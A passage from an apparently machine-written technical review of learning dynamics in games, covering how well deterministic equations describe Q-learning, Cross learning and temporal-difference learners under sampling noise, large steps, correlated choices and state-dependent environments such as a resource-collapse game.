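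It is unclear how much this matters in actual markets. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) finds little evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2026), in *Artificial Collusion*, see no reason yet for competition agencies to be overly suspicious of pricing algorithms, except where firms use them to carry out a cartel agreement or program them to collude. Coupling seems most plausible where firms must act at the same time, as in repeated auctions, and least plausible among shops that change their prices at different times.

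### Testing for unequal updating

A modeller can check whether unequal updating matters for a particular program without deriving new equations. Under full updating, raising all of a learner's initial values by the same amount leaves its choices unchanged, and so does changing the discount factor in a game with a single situation. If either change affects the learners' behaviour, the full-updating equations do not describe that behaviour.

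To test the initial values, the modeller keeps the initial choice probabilities fixed and starts the program from both low and high values. Goll and colleagues' two levels, the lowest and highest rewards divided by $1-\gamma$, are a sensible choice. Next, the modeller keeps the initial values fixed and tries several discount factors, including 0. Each setting needs many runs because the timing of a single run depends heavily on chance. The modeller should also compare whole paths, not only their endpoints, because in the Prisoner's Dilemma with a discount factor of 0, the learners reached the predicted rest point by a different path from the predicted one.

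The fading-memory rule has no discount factor, but adding a constant to every reward serves the same purpose. The constant makes no difference under full updating, but a learner that updates only the chosen action may start to favour whichever action it already takes more often.

Passing the test supports the equations only for the settings the modeller tried and the length of the runs. Goll and colleagues therefore recommend checking every remembered value as well as the choice probabilities. In their two-million-round run, the probabilities looked constant while the values of defecting were still slowly rising.

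## Checking the equations when samples are few and steps are large

Learners that update all their actions equally can still deviate from the equations, because the derivation also assumes infinitely many rounds per update, vanishingly small steps and independent choices. No actual program meets the first two conditions exactly. Small batches of rounds add noise, large steps make learners overshoot, and correlated choices change the average rewards that drive learning.

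### Noise from small batches

A learner that plays $N$ rounds between updates has to estimate each average reward from a sample. Suppose the second coin machine picks heads 70 per cent of the time. Heads then earns the first machine 0.4 on average, but any single round pays 1 or −1, with a standard deviation of about 0.92. The average over a batch has a standard deviation of $0.92/\sqrt N$, which is 0.29 for 10 rounds and 0.029 for 1,000. The update becomes

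$$Q_i\leftarrow(1-\alpha)Q_i+R_i+\frac{\xi_i}{\sqrt N},$$

where $\xi_i$ is a random number with mean zero and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of a single round's reward.

Forgetting keeps this noise from piling up. If the other learner's behaviour is fixed, the variance $V$ of the remembered value settles where $V=(1-\alpha)^2V+\sigma^2/N$, so

$$V=\frac{\sigma^2}{N\alpha(2-\alpha)} .$$

The softmax rule multiplies remembered values by $\beta$ to determine the choices. At a fixed temperature $T=\alpha/\beta$ and small $\alpha$, the variance of these scaled values is therefore about $\beta\sigma^2/(2TN)$. Dividing both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ by ten reduces this variance as much as playing ten times as many rounds per batch.

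Galla tested the effect of batch size with learners that know their forgone payoffs, so the only noise comes from the opponent's choices. He used the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, $\beta=0.5$, and memory-loss rates $\alpha$ of 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. With ten rounds per batch, single runs fluctuated, but the average of 1,000 runs reproduced the noise-free path. At $\alpha=0.5$ the temperature is 1, and the predicted rest point is 23 per cent cooperation. Play scattered around this point, and the scatter narrowed as $1/\sqrt N$ for batches of $N=10$, 100 and 1,000 rounds. Linearising his rule gives standard deviations of about 1.4, 0.4 and 0.14 percentage points for these batch sizes, so even ten rounds per batch are enough for most purposes here.

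Noise matters more in rock-scissors-paper. Galla gave ties a reward of zero and set $\alpha=0.01$ and $\beta=0.1$. Without noise, the learners spiral in towards playing each action a third of the time. With ten rounds per batch, they kept cycling around that point. The same linear calculation puts the standard deviation of each action's probability at about 6.7 percentage points.

The cycles have a fairly regular period even though the noise is random. A disturbance near the centre takes about 108 updates to circle it once, by which time it has shrunk to 40 per cent of its original size. New disturbances arrive before the old ones die out, and those that happen to push in time with the rotation build up. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the learners return to the rest point without circling it, so the noise produces only scatter.

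Averaging over runs hides such cycles. In *Cycles of cooperation and defection in imperfect learning*, Galla (2011) let two players choose among always cooperating, always defecting and tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's previous move. With ten rounds per batch, single runs swung between cooperation and defection indefinitely, while the average of 100 runs followed the deterministic rule closely. The swings cancelled in the average because the runs were at different points in their cycles. He adds that small batches are probably the realistic case for people in experiments.

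Noise-driven cycles can also change what learners earn. In *Effects of noise on convergent game learning dynamics*, Sanders, Galla and Shapiro (2011) studied matching pennies under a rule that pulls each player towards its own past strategies and converges without noise. Sampling noise kept the players circling the equilibrium. When the players used different learning parameters, one could earn a positive average payoff, although both earn zero at the equilibrium.

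### Overshooting with large steps

Larger batches cannot correct an error that comes from the size of the steps. Suppose the batches are infinite, so there is no noise, and let $\delta$ and $\kappa$ again be small deviations from the centre of rock-scissors-paper. With ties worth zero, $A$ and $B$ are the same matrix, and one update gives

$$\delta\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\delta+\frac\beta3A\kappa,\qquad \kappa\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\kappa+\frac\beta3A\delta .$$

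The relevant eigenvalues of $A$ are $\pm i\sqrt3$, so those of the whole update are

$$1-\alpha\pm\frac{i\beta}{\sqrt3}.$$

In discrete time a rest point is stable if every eigenvalue has a modulus below 1. Here this means $(1-\alpha)^2+\beta^2/3<1$, or

$$\alpha>\alpha_c=1-\sqrt{1-\frac{\beta^2}{3}} .$$

Galla writes $\lambda$ for the memory-loss rate $\alpha$ and $\Gamma$ for the choice sensitivity $\beta$, so in his notation the limit is $\lambda_c=1-\sqrt{1-\Gamma^2/3}$. At $\beta=0.1$ the limit is about 0.0017. His learners with $\alpha=0.01$ were well above it, so only noise could keep them cycling.

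The instability arises because each discrete update moves the learners in a straight line. Without memory loss, the smooth equation moves them around a closed loop, but a discrete update follows the tangent to the loop and always ends slightly outside it. At $\beta=0.1$ and $\alpha=0$, each update increases the distance from the centre by about 0.17 per cent, or about a fifth per loop. In Galla's simulations, the learners drifted to the edges of the triangle even with infinite batches, and finite batches made them drift faster.

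The limit can matter at ordinary settings. For the two coin machines, the same calculation gives eigenvalues of $1-\alpha\pm i\beta$. With full updating, $\alpha=0.1$ and $\beta=0.5$, their modulus is about 1.03, so the machines spiral away from even choices, although they converge under the continuous equations. Dividing both parameters by ten leaves the temperature at 0.2 and makes the rest point stable. Shrinking them together always achieves this once the steps are small enough, because the pull of forgetting is proportional to the step size, while the overshoot is proportional to its square.

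For a Q-learner with full updating, substituting $\alpha=\eta$ and $\beta=\eta/T$ turns the rock-scissors-paper condition into

$$\eta<\frac{6T^2}{1+3T^2}.$$

At $T=0.1$ the learning rate must be below about 0.058. Lowering the temperature to get closer to the Nash equilibrium therefore requires lowering the learning rate much faster.

How much a large step matters also depends on the rule. In the congestion games that Falniowski and Mertikopoulos studied, a discrete model of competition within a species converges for every parameter value, but a model in which players imitate more successful players can become unstable or chaotic when steps are large.

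### Why small steps are accurate only for a limited time

As noted earlier, Börgers and Sarin's theorem for Cross learning covers only a fixed stretch of time, and at a constant learning rate the learners eventually lock into one action each. A single Cross learner whose two actions both always pay 1 shows how this happens. The replicator equation predicts no change. If the learner takes the first action with probability $x$, then $x$ rises by $\eta(1-x)$ with probability $x$ and falls by $\eta x$ otherwise. The expected change is zero, but the variance is $\eta^2x(1-x)$, and a short calculation gives

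$$E[x'(1-x')]=(1-\eta^2)\,x(1-x),$$

where $x'$ is the probability after the round. The quantity $x(1-x)$ is zero only when the learner always takes the same action, and its expected value shrinks towards zero. It halves in about $0.69/\eta^2$ rounds, which is $0.69/\eta$ in the equation's units of time. With $\eta=0.1$ this takes 69 rounds, and with $\eta=0.001$ about 693,000.

The replicator equation predicts that two Cross learners that start at even choices in matching pennies will stay there. With a win worth 1 and a loss worth 0, their typical distance from even choices instead grows as $\eta\sqrt n/2$ over the first $n$ rounds. At $\eta=0.001$, it reaches 0.1 after 40,000 rounds, about the time that three loops around the equilibrium would take. If this growth continued, the distance would reach 0.5, the distance to the nearest edge, after about a million rounds. Once each learner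 always plays the same action, the one that is losing never tries the other action, which would win.

A learner can also lock in to the worse of two actions when nobody else is learning. Suppose a Cross learner starts out equally likely to choose either action, and the actions always give rewards of 0.6 and 0.5. Under a diffusion approximation, its chance of ending on the worse action is about 4 per cent at $\eta=0.1$ and negligible at $\eta=0.01$.

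Results for learners whose steps shrink over time are more favourable, but they depend on how the steps shrink. Hopkins and Posch (2003), in *Attainability of Boundary Points under Reinforcement Learning*, compare two rules. In Ido Erev and Alvin Roth's rule, a learner keeps a running total of the rewards from each action and chooses actions in proportion to their totals. In Brian Arthur's variant, the learner also rescales the totals after round $n$ so that they add up to $Cn$, for some constant $C$. The average motion of both rules follows the replicator equation or a close variant.

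Suppose one action always pays 2, the other always pays 1, and a learner has so far kept taking the worse one. Under the Erev–Roth rule, the probability of the better action falls roughly as $1/n$. The sum of $1/n$ over all future rounds is infinite, so the learner is certain to try the better action again. Under Arthur's rule, the probability falls as $n^{-1/C}$. If $C<1$, the sum is finite, so the learner may never try that action again. Under Cross learning, the probability falls geometrically, which is faster still. Hopkins and Posch accordingly report that Arthur's rule can end at points that are unstable under the replicator equation, and prove that the Erev–Roth rule has zero probability of ending at a point that is not a Nash equilibrium.

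They also found that several earlier proofs about these rules applied standard theorems at points where each learner takes only one action, and the theorems do not hold there. The conclusions were still essentially right. According to Ianni, Posch had shown that learners with shrinking steps can keep cycling around the replicator loops in matching pennies.

Softmax learners with memory loss do not lock into one action, because their remembered values stay bounded and every action keeps some minimum probability. If there is only one stable rest point, their policies can fluctuate around it indefinitely. If there are several, as in the stag hunt at a low temperature, an unlikely run of action choices can eventually move a pair of learners from one stable rest point to another, a move that the equations rule out.

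### How large batches had to be

Barfuss (2022), in *Dynamical systems as a level of cognitive analysis of multi-agent learning*, compared single runs with a deterministic equation at several batch sizes. The learners used only the rewards they received and updated their choice probabilities 100 times per run. One test was a version of matching pennies in which a kicker and a goalkeeper sometimes swap roles. With batches of 50 rounds, ten runs looked little like the predicted spiral. They matched it well at 500 rounds and almost perfectly at 2,500. When the equation predicted a repeating cycle instead of a rest point, a close match took 5,000 rounds per batch, or half a million per run. Barfuss explains that errors spread more easily on a cycle because nothing pulls the learner back to the right place on it. Goll and colleagues summarise the batch sizes that worked as about 1,000 to 10,000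 rounds.

These numbers seem to conflict with Galla's and with *Learning to play public good games* (Bladon and Galla, 2011), which found its noise calculation a good approximation even for players that update after every round. But Barfuss wanted each run to follow the noise-free path, while Bladon and Galla predicted the size and frequency of the fluctuations around it. Bladon and Galla's players also knew what they would have earned from the actions they didn't choose.

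A learner that sees only the rewards it receives needs larger batches because it tries action $i$ in only about $Nx_i$ of the $N$ rounds. The noise in that action's average is therefore proportional to $1/\sqrt{Nx_i}$. An action with probability 0.01 does not occur in 61 per cent of 50-round batches, and its value then stays unchanged, as in ordinary Q-learning. No batch size is always large enough. In the long cooperative phase described earlier, one learner defected about once in 270,000 rounds, so 96 per cent of 10,000-round batches would contain no defection.

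Reusing old experience does not always remove the need for many new rounds. Barfuss (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in the Infinite Memory Limit*, replaced most of the new rounds with remembered ones, which cut the interaction needed from about 500,000 rounds to 5,100. This worked well for a single learner, but in matching pennies the paths no longer matched the equation. Barfuss attributes this to the method ignoring the other agents' actions. Remembered rewards come from rounds in which the opponent was behaving differently.

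### Correlated choices

The formula $R_i=(Ay)_i$ can fail when learners share a source of randomness or respond to another common signal. Suppose both coin machines read the same random number between 0 and 1 in each round, and each picks heads if the number is below its own probability of heads. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.7, the second machine always picks heads when the first does, but only a quarter of the time when the first picks tails.

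| | Heads, independent | Tails, independent | Heads, shared number | Tails, shared number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First machine's average reward | 0.4 | −0.4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Second machine's average reward | −0.2 | 0.2 | −0.71 | −1 |

The second machine now earns more from heads than from tails, so it learns in the opposite direction from the one the equations predict. If both machines average their rewards per use, have perfect memory and are equally sensitive, putting these conditional averages into the growth equations gives

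$$\dot p\propto p\,(q-p),\qquad \dot q\propto(1-q)(q-p)$$

for their probabilities of heads $p$ and $q$, as long as $q>p$. The product $p(1-q)$ stays constant, and the machines come to rest when both pick heads about 76 per cent of the time. Their picks then always match. The second machine loses every round, but it has no reason to change because both its actions earn −1.

When the learners' choices are correlated, larger batches and smaller steps only make them follow the wrong averages more precisely. Knowing the forgone payoffs corrects the expected updates. A learner that updates its estimate for heads every round, using what heads would have earned, averages over all the opponent's picks, so its expected updates agree with $(Ay)_i$. The rewards it actually receives can still differ from the prediction.

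### A checking procedure

The modeller first computes the path the equations predict, then runs the program many times from the same starting probabilities, with a separate source of randomness for each learner. A hundred runs are usually enough to estimate an average path and its spread. Plotting a few single runs and averaging each run's distance from the rest point also helps, because averaging the probabilities can hide cycles.

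The modeller then varies the batch size and the step size separately. For the batch size, they multiply $N$ by 10 and by 100 while keeping $\alpha$ and $\beta$ fixed. For the step size, they divide $\alpha$ and $\beta$ by the same number, which leaves the temperature unchanged, and measure time as the number of updates multiplied by $\beta$. For Cross learning, the step size is $\eta$ and time is the number of rounds multiplied by $\eta$.

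| What the runs do | Likely cause | What should confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Scatter around the predicted path | sampling noise | the spread halves when $N$ is four times as large |
| Cycle singly, while their average settles | noise sustaining a damped rotation | the cycles shrink as $1/\sqrt N$ |
| Spiral outwards where the equations predict rest, even with very large batches | overshooting | smaller steps remove the spiral |
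| Follow the path, then lock in or jump to another rest point | a limit valid only for a bounded time | smaller steps delay the departure |
| Follow a different average path, which larger batches correct but smaller steps do not | unequal updating | the tests of initial values and discount factor |
| Follow a different average path whatever the batch and step size | correlated choices, or a wrong payoff matrix | joint frequencies of actions differ from the products $x_iy_m$ |

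To check the last row, the modeller holds the choice probabilities fixed for a few thousand rounds and counts how often each pair of actions occurs. Over a long run of learning, the learners' probabilities would rise and fall together or in turn, so the pair frequencies would differ from the products of the overall frequencies even if the learners chose independently in each round.

With the largest Lyapunov exponent of 0.036 found earlier for rock-scissors-paper, making the batches a hundred times larger cuts the noise tenfold but extends the agreement between a run and the equations by only about 64 units of time. For chaotic games, the modeller should therefore compare how often the learners visit each region of the state space, and what they earn on average, instead of comparing paths.

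## Adding an environment that changes with the learners' actions

In every game so far, the reward table has stayed the same whatever the learners did. But in a fishery, heavy fishing reduces the stock, which reduces everyone's later catches. A model of learners in such an environment has to include the environment's state and how the learners' actions change it.

### States, transitions and discounted rewards

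A *state* is a condition of the environment, such as a healthy or depleted fish stock, and each state has its own reward table. A *transition probability* $P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that the environment moves from state $s$ to state $s'$ when the learners take the combination of actions $a$. The reward tables and transition probabilities together make up a *stochastic game*. The games in earlier sections are stochastic games with only one state.

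*Caring for the future can turn tragedy into comedy* (Barfuss, Donges and colleagues, 2020) introduced a stochastic game about the risk of ecological collapse. *Supplementary Information for Collective Cooperative Intelligence* (Barfuss, 2024) gives a version for two learners with two states, prosperous and degraded. In the prosperous state, each learner can cooperate by contributing 5 to a common pool, which is multiplied by 1.2 and split equally between the two. A learner that defects contributes nothing but still gets its share. The table gives the first learner's reward as long as the environment does not collapse.

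| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1 | −2 |
| Defect | 3 | 0 |

Each defector adds 0.1 to the probability that the environment collapses in that round. Both learners receive −5 in the round of the collapse and in every round in the degraded state, whatever they do. The environment recovers with a probability of 0.01 per round, so the degraded state lasts 100 rounds on average.

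A learner that looked only at the current round would defect. To take later rounds into account, it values a sequence of rewards $r_0,r_1,r_2,\dots$ by the *discounted future reward*

$$(1-\gamma)\,(r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2r_2+\cdots),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. At $\gamma=0.75$, a reward ten rounds away counts for about 6 per cent as much as one now, and at $\gamma=0.95$ for about 60 per cent. The factor $1-\gamma$ keeps the total on the same scale as a single reward.

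### State-coupled replicator dynamics

*State-coupled replicator dynamics* (Hennes, Tuyls and Rauterberg, 2009) presents one way to write the learning equations. Each learner has a separate set of choice probabilities for each state, and each set has its own replicator equation.

The modeller first works out the share of rounds $\chi_s$ that the environment spends in each state $s$ in the long run, given how the learners currently behave. The next step is to build a payoff matrix for each state. To fill in one entry of the matrix for state $s$, the modeller supposes that the learners always take a particular pair of actions in $s$ and behave as before in all other states. The entry is the first learner's average reward per round over all the states. With $A^s$ for this matrix, and $x_s$ and $y_s$ for the learners' probabilities in state $s$, the first learner's equation is

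$$\dot x_{si}=\chi_s\,x_{si}\,\big[(A^sy_s)_i-x_s\cdot A^sy_s\big].$$

The factor $\chi_s$ appears because a learner can revise its behaviour in a state only if it visits that state. The equations for different states are coupled because $\chi_s$ and $A^s$ both depend on what the learners do in other states.

In the tipping environment, actions matter only in the prosperous state, so one matrix is enough. If both learners always defect, the environment collapses with probability 0.2 and recovers with probability 0.01, so it is prosperous in $0.01/0.21$, or about 4.8 per cent, of rounds. Their average reward is −4.81. The same calculation for the other pairs of strategies gives the following matrix.

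| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1 | −4.75 |
| Defect | −4.35 | −4.81 |

Cooperating is now better whatever the other learner does, so the equations predict that the pair will end up cooperating from any start where both actions have positive probability. But if both learners begin by mostly defecting, the advantage of cooperating is only 0.055, and $\chi_s$ reduces the speed of learning by a further factor of 21. Cooperation therefore gains on defection about 2,000 times more slowly than when both mostly cooperate.

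This prediction depends on how the learners value the future. The matrix contains long-run averages, which give a reward a thousand rounds from now the same weight as an immediate one. Hennes and his co-authors assumed learners that use a rule like Cross learning. Each time these learners return to a state, they update its action probabilities using their average reward since their previous visit. Most reinforcement learners instead discount future rewards.

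### The deterministic limit of temporal-difference learning

*Temporal-difference learning* is a family of rules, including Q-learning, that estimate an action's value from its immediate reward and the estimated value of the next state. Barfuss, Donges and Kurths (2019), in *Deterministic limit of temporal difference reinforcement learning for stochastic games*, derived equations for this family using the same approach as the fixed-table derivation, separating the rounds in which learners interact from the moments at which they adapt.

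The learner keeps a value $Q_{si}$ for each action $i$ in each state $s$. After it takes that action, receives reward $r$ and reaches state $s'$, Q-learning makes the change

$$Q_{si}\leftarrow Q_{si}+\eta\,\big[(1-\gamma)r+\gamma\max_kQ_{s'k}-Q_{si}\big].$$

The term in brackets is the *temporal-difference error*, the gap between the new estimate and the old one. After a batch of $K$ rounds, the learner averages the errors for each action in each state over the rounds in which it took that action in that state. The fixed-table equations also required this per-use average.

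As $K$ goes to infinity, these averages approach their expected values. The reward becomes $R_{si}$, the average immediate reward of action $i$ in state $s$. The term for the next state becomes $N_{si}$, the average value of wherever that action leads. As before, the softmax rule lets $T\log x_{si}$ replace $Q_{si}$. The average error is then

$$D_{si}=(1-\gamma)R_{si}+\gamma N_{si}-T\log x_{si},$$

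and the choice probabilities change by

$$x_{si}\leftarrow\frac{x_{si}\,e^{\eta D_{si}/T}}{\sum_k x_{sk}\,e^{\eta D_{sk}/T}} .$$

The other learners' behaviour enters through $R_{si}$ and $N_{si}$. With only one state, $N_{si}$ is the same for every action and cancels, leaving Q-learning with full updating and rewards scaled by $1-\gamma$.

Barfuss and colleagues also apply the method to two other algorithms. SARSA values the next state by the action the learner takes there, not by the best one. An *actor-critic* learner keeps a separate record of how good each state is. The actor-critic learner's averaged equation has no $T\log x_{si}$ term, so it behaves like a learner with perfect memory.

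To use these rules, a learner must observe its own action, its own reward and the current state. It does not need to know the reward tables, the transition probabilities or the other learners' actions. This is still more information than an independent learner had before the environment was added, and the state can reveal something about the other learners. In the tipping environment, a learner that cooperates and then sees a collapse could infer that the other learner defected.

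The limit requires accurate value estimates as well as large batches. The published batch formula values the next state using the estimates the learner held before the batch began, and averaging over more rounds does not correct them. The limiting equations use the exact values for the learners' current behaviour, so a program matches them only if it also improves its estimates during the batch while keeping its choice probabilities fixed. *Perspectives on adaptive dynamical systems* (2023) accordingly treats the equations as an idealisation in which each agent learns as though it knew exactly how its surroundings work and how the others currently behave.

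### Two examples with two states

The first test case in the 2019 paper extends matching pennies to a goalkeeper and a penalty kicker. The goalkeeper wins 1 if both choose the same side, and otherwise the kicker wins 1. The two swap roles if the first player goes left while keeping goal, and swap back if it kicks right, so only the first player can change the state. The temperature is 0.2, and all runs start from the same probabilities.

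| Discount factor | Learning rate | Q-learning and SARSA | Actor-critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 | settle at even choices after about 600 updates | apparently chaotic |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | repeat a cycle, earning about 0.5 each on average | end in a corner, earning 1 and 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.02 | settle | apparently chaotic |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | settle | apparently chaotic |

The cycle at a learning rate of 0.8 comes from overshooting. When the learners choose between actions almost evenly, the two states have almost the same value, so the future term has almost no effect on which action is better. Each state then behaves like ordinary matching pennies with rewards scaled by $1-\gamma$. The eigenvalues of one update are $1-\eta\pm i\eta(1-\gamma)/(2T)$. With these settings, their modulus falls below 1 when the discount factor $\gamma$ exceeds 0.51. In the simulations, the learners likewise began to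 settle at a discount factor slightly above 0.5.

The actor-critic result in the corner is less convincing. The second player loses every round there, although the equations favour its other action. Barfuss and colleagues explain that it cannot switch because its probability of playing the losing action has reached 1. But the exact update never turns a positive probability into zero, so the 1 probably comes from computer rounding. Without rounding, the player would eventually leave the corner, as learners with perfect memory do in rock-scissors-paper.

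In the second example, the learners play a different version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in each state. Mutual cooperation gives each learner a reward of 3 in the first state and 4 in the second, while mutual defection gives each 2 in the first and 1 in the second. A lone defector gets 10 in either state and its partner gets nothing. The state changes with probability 0.9 if the learners' actions differ and 0.1 if they match. The pair does best by taking turns, with one learner defecting in the first state and the other in the second, so that each receives 5 per round on average.

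At a discount factor of 0.45 and a temperature of 0.2, SARSA learners came close to this arrangement, with average rewards of almost 5, while Q-learners earned clearly less. Actor-critic learners reached it exactly from one starting point but always defected when they started from another. The lack of a forgetting term therefore helped actor-critic learners in one game and hurt them in the other.

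When both learners started with equal probabilities for each action in both states, none of the three algorithms found the turn-taking arrangement at any discount factor. When the starting probabilities were 0.51 and 0.49, all three found it above a critical discount factor. The equal start fails because the game treats the learners alike, so identical learners that follow a deterministic equation from the same starting point stay identical and cannot take turns. Chance would soon make two actual programs differ, so they would be unlikely to reach the outcome the equations predict in this case.

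### When self-interested learners preserve the resource

In the tipping environment, whether discounting learners cooperate depends on whether the damage from a collapse outweighs the immediate gain from defecting. Suppose both learners always cooperate and one considers defecting once. Its average reward in that round rises from 1 to $0.9\times3+0.1\times(-5)=2.2$, a gain of 1.2. But the probability that the environment is degraded in the next round rises by 0.1. The degraded state costs 6 per round compared with mutual cooperation, and lasts into the following round with probability 0.99. Before multiplying by $1-\gamma$, which affects both sides equally, cooperation is the better choice if

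$$0.1\,\gamma\,\frac{6}{1-0.99\gamma}>1.2 ,$$

which means that $\gamma$ must exceed 0.67.

If both always defect, a prosperous environment is worth less because it will probably collapse soon anyway. Cooperating once costs 1.3 in immediate reward and lowers the probability of collapse by 0.1. The prosperous state now pays only 4 more per round than the degraded one, and this advantage shrinks by a factor of 0.79 each round before discounting. Cooperation is then the better choice only if

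$$0.1\,\gamma\,\frac{4}{1-0.79\gamma}>1.3 ,$$

or $\gamma>0.91$.

Between these limits, both mutual cooperation and mutual defection are stable, and the outcome depends on where the learners start. For actor-critic learners that start with the same probability of cooperating, the averaged equations give the following thresholds.

| Discount factor | Starting probability needed to end in cooperation |
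|---|---|
| 0.65 | cooperation is never stable |
| 0.70 | above 85 per cent |
| 0.75 | above 61 per cent |
| 0.80 | above 40 per cent |
| 0.85 | above 21 per cent |
| 0.90 | above 4 per cent |
| 0.95 | any positive probability |

*Collective cooperative intelligence* (Barfuss, Flack and colleagues, 2025) reports results from running the equations from 250 random starting points at each discount factor. Every run led to defection below 0.7 and to cooperation above 0.85, so the range with both outcomes was narrower than the limits of 0.67 and 0.91. Near each limit, few starting points lead to the less common outcome, so random sampling can miss it.

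When the learners start with different probabilities of cooperating, a tiny change in one of those probabilities can decide the outcome. At a discount factor of 0.75, Barfuss started one learner at 0.95 and varied the other. The pair ended in defection if the second learner started at 0.1647584 and in cooperation if it started at 0.1647587. The two paths nearest the threshold between these outcomes appeared to have settled after about 180 updates, close to the unstable point at which both learners cooperate with probability 0.61. They stayed almost still for over 200 more updates before separating.

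The outcome can also depend on earlier discount factors. Barfuss and colleagues slowly raised the discount factor of two SARSA learners from 0.6 to about 0.9, then lowered it again, while they kept learning. The pair switched from defection to cooperation at about 0.83 but did not switch back until the discount factor fell to about 0.7. The temperature, set by trial and error, was about 0.017. In the equations, less exploration moves the switching points further apart, towards 0.91 and 0.67. The stag hunt showed the same kind of dependence on history, as a temporary rise in temperature moved the learners permanently.

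Each learner preserves the resource for its own later rewards and doesn't need to reward or punish the other. Their choice probabilities depend only on the state, so neither can respond to a particular defection.

That motive weakens in a larger group, because each learner has less influence on the risk of collapse. Barfuss and colleagues (2020) found that, with many actors, the critical impact of a collapse approaches a fixed amount per actor, which does not depend on how much the common pool multiplies contributions. In the version above, if one defector among $N$ learners adds $0.2/N$ to the collapse probability and $\gamma=0.9$, mutual cooperation is stable for two learners when each learner's reward in the degraded state is below about −0.9 per round. With 100 learners, that reward must be below about −265.

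### When learners misread the state

The equations above assume that every learner sees the true state. Barfuss and Mann (2021), in *Modeling the effects of environmental and perceptual uncertainty using deterministic reinforcement learning*, drop that assumption. Their learners receive an observation that may be wrong or incomplete, and treat it as if it were the state. The learners do no extra reasoning, but the modeller must work out how often each state lies behind each observation. If $O(o\mid s)$ is the probability of observation $o$ in state $s$, Bayes' rule gives

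$$B(s\mid o)=\frac{O(o\mid s)\,\chi_s}{\sum_{s'}O(o\mid s')\,\chi_{s'}} .$$

The modeller then averages rewards and next-state values with these weights.

Since $\chi_s$ depends on behaviour, the same observation can mean different things as learning proceeds. Suppose a sensor in the tipping environment reports the wrong state 10 per cent of the time. If both learners always defect, the environment is prosperous in 4.8 per cent of rounds, and a reading of "prosperous" is correct 31 per cent of the time. If both cooperate 99 per cent of the time, the same reading is correct 98 per cent of the time.

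Learners sometimes do better with less information. In the examples that Barfuss and Mann studied, partial observation helped a single learner harvest a renewable resource better and learn faster, stabilised chaotic learning in a zero-sum game, and in some cases led learners out of a social dilemma. It could also create what they call catastrophic limit cycles. Learners with partial observation often needed to explore more and give less weight to future rewards to reach the good outcomes. A modeller therefore cannot assume that better sensors or more patient learners will improve cooperation.

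### When the environment moves as fast as the learning

The fixed-table derivation requires the external environment to change more slowly than the learners. In the multi-state equations, the states must instead change many times between updates so that long-run averages apply. Only the reward tables and transition probabilities have to stay fixed.

This requirement is hard to meet when important events are rare. If a learner in the tipping environment defects in 1 per cent of prosperous rounds, 1,000 such rounds contain about ten defections. If the other learner cooperates in those ten rounds, the chance that none of them causes a collapse is 35 per cent. Defecting then appears to earn a reward of 3 with no risk, and the learner shifts towards it, whereas the averaged equation includes the full expected loss from collapse at every update. The batch sizes found adequate for matching pennies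 may therefore be too small here.

If the environment and the learners change at similar speeds, neither set of assumptions holds. For example, fishers may revise their habits every season while the fish stock takes ten seasons to respond. They can learn to fish heavily while the stock is still healthy, because the rewards they observe have not yet fallen. The long-run shares $\chi_s$ describe that period poorly, so the modeller has to track the current state as a variable alongside the choice probabilities.

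*Theory of collective learning in populations of adaptive agents* (Jung, Asnacios and colleagues, 2026) makes progress on a related problem by modelling large groups of simple agents, such as microrobots, whose movement, memory and learning can overlap in time. Its equations for how behaviour spreads through the group match simulations well, even when the time scales are only partly separate. But these agents are not independent learners, because they compare rewards when they meet, and the one with the lower reward usually copies the other's behaviour and memory. The result shows that overlapping time scales can be tractable, but it does not supply the missing equations for Q-learning.

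Chance fluctuations can also change which outcome the learners reach. Barfuss and colleagues cite a comparison with stochastic simulations in which such fluctuations made learning to cooperate much easier. The thresholds for the tipping environment do not account for them, so they may underestimate how often actual programs would cooperate.

The number of states is also a practical limit. Finding the exact values requires solving a system of equations for each learner, with one equation per state, which Barfuss and colleagues consider infeasible for large systems. Two fish stocks with 100 possible levels each give 10,000 combined states, and each further stock multiplies that number by 100.
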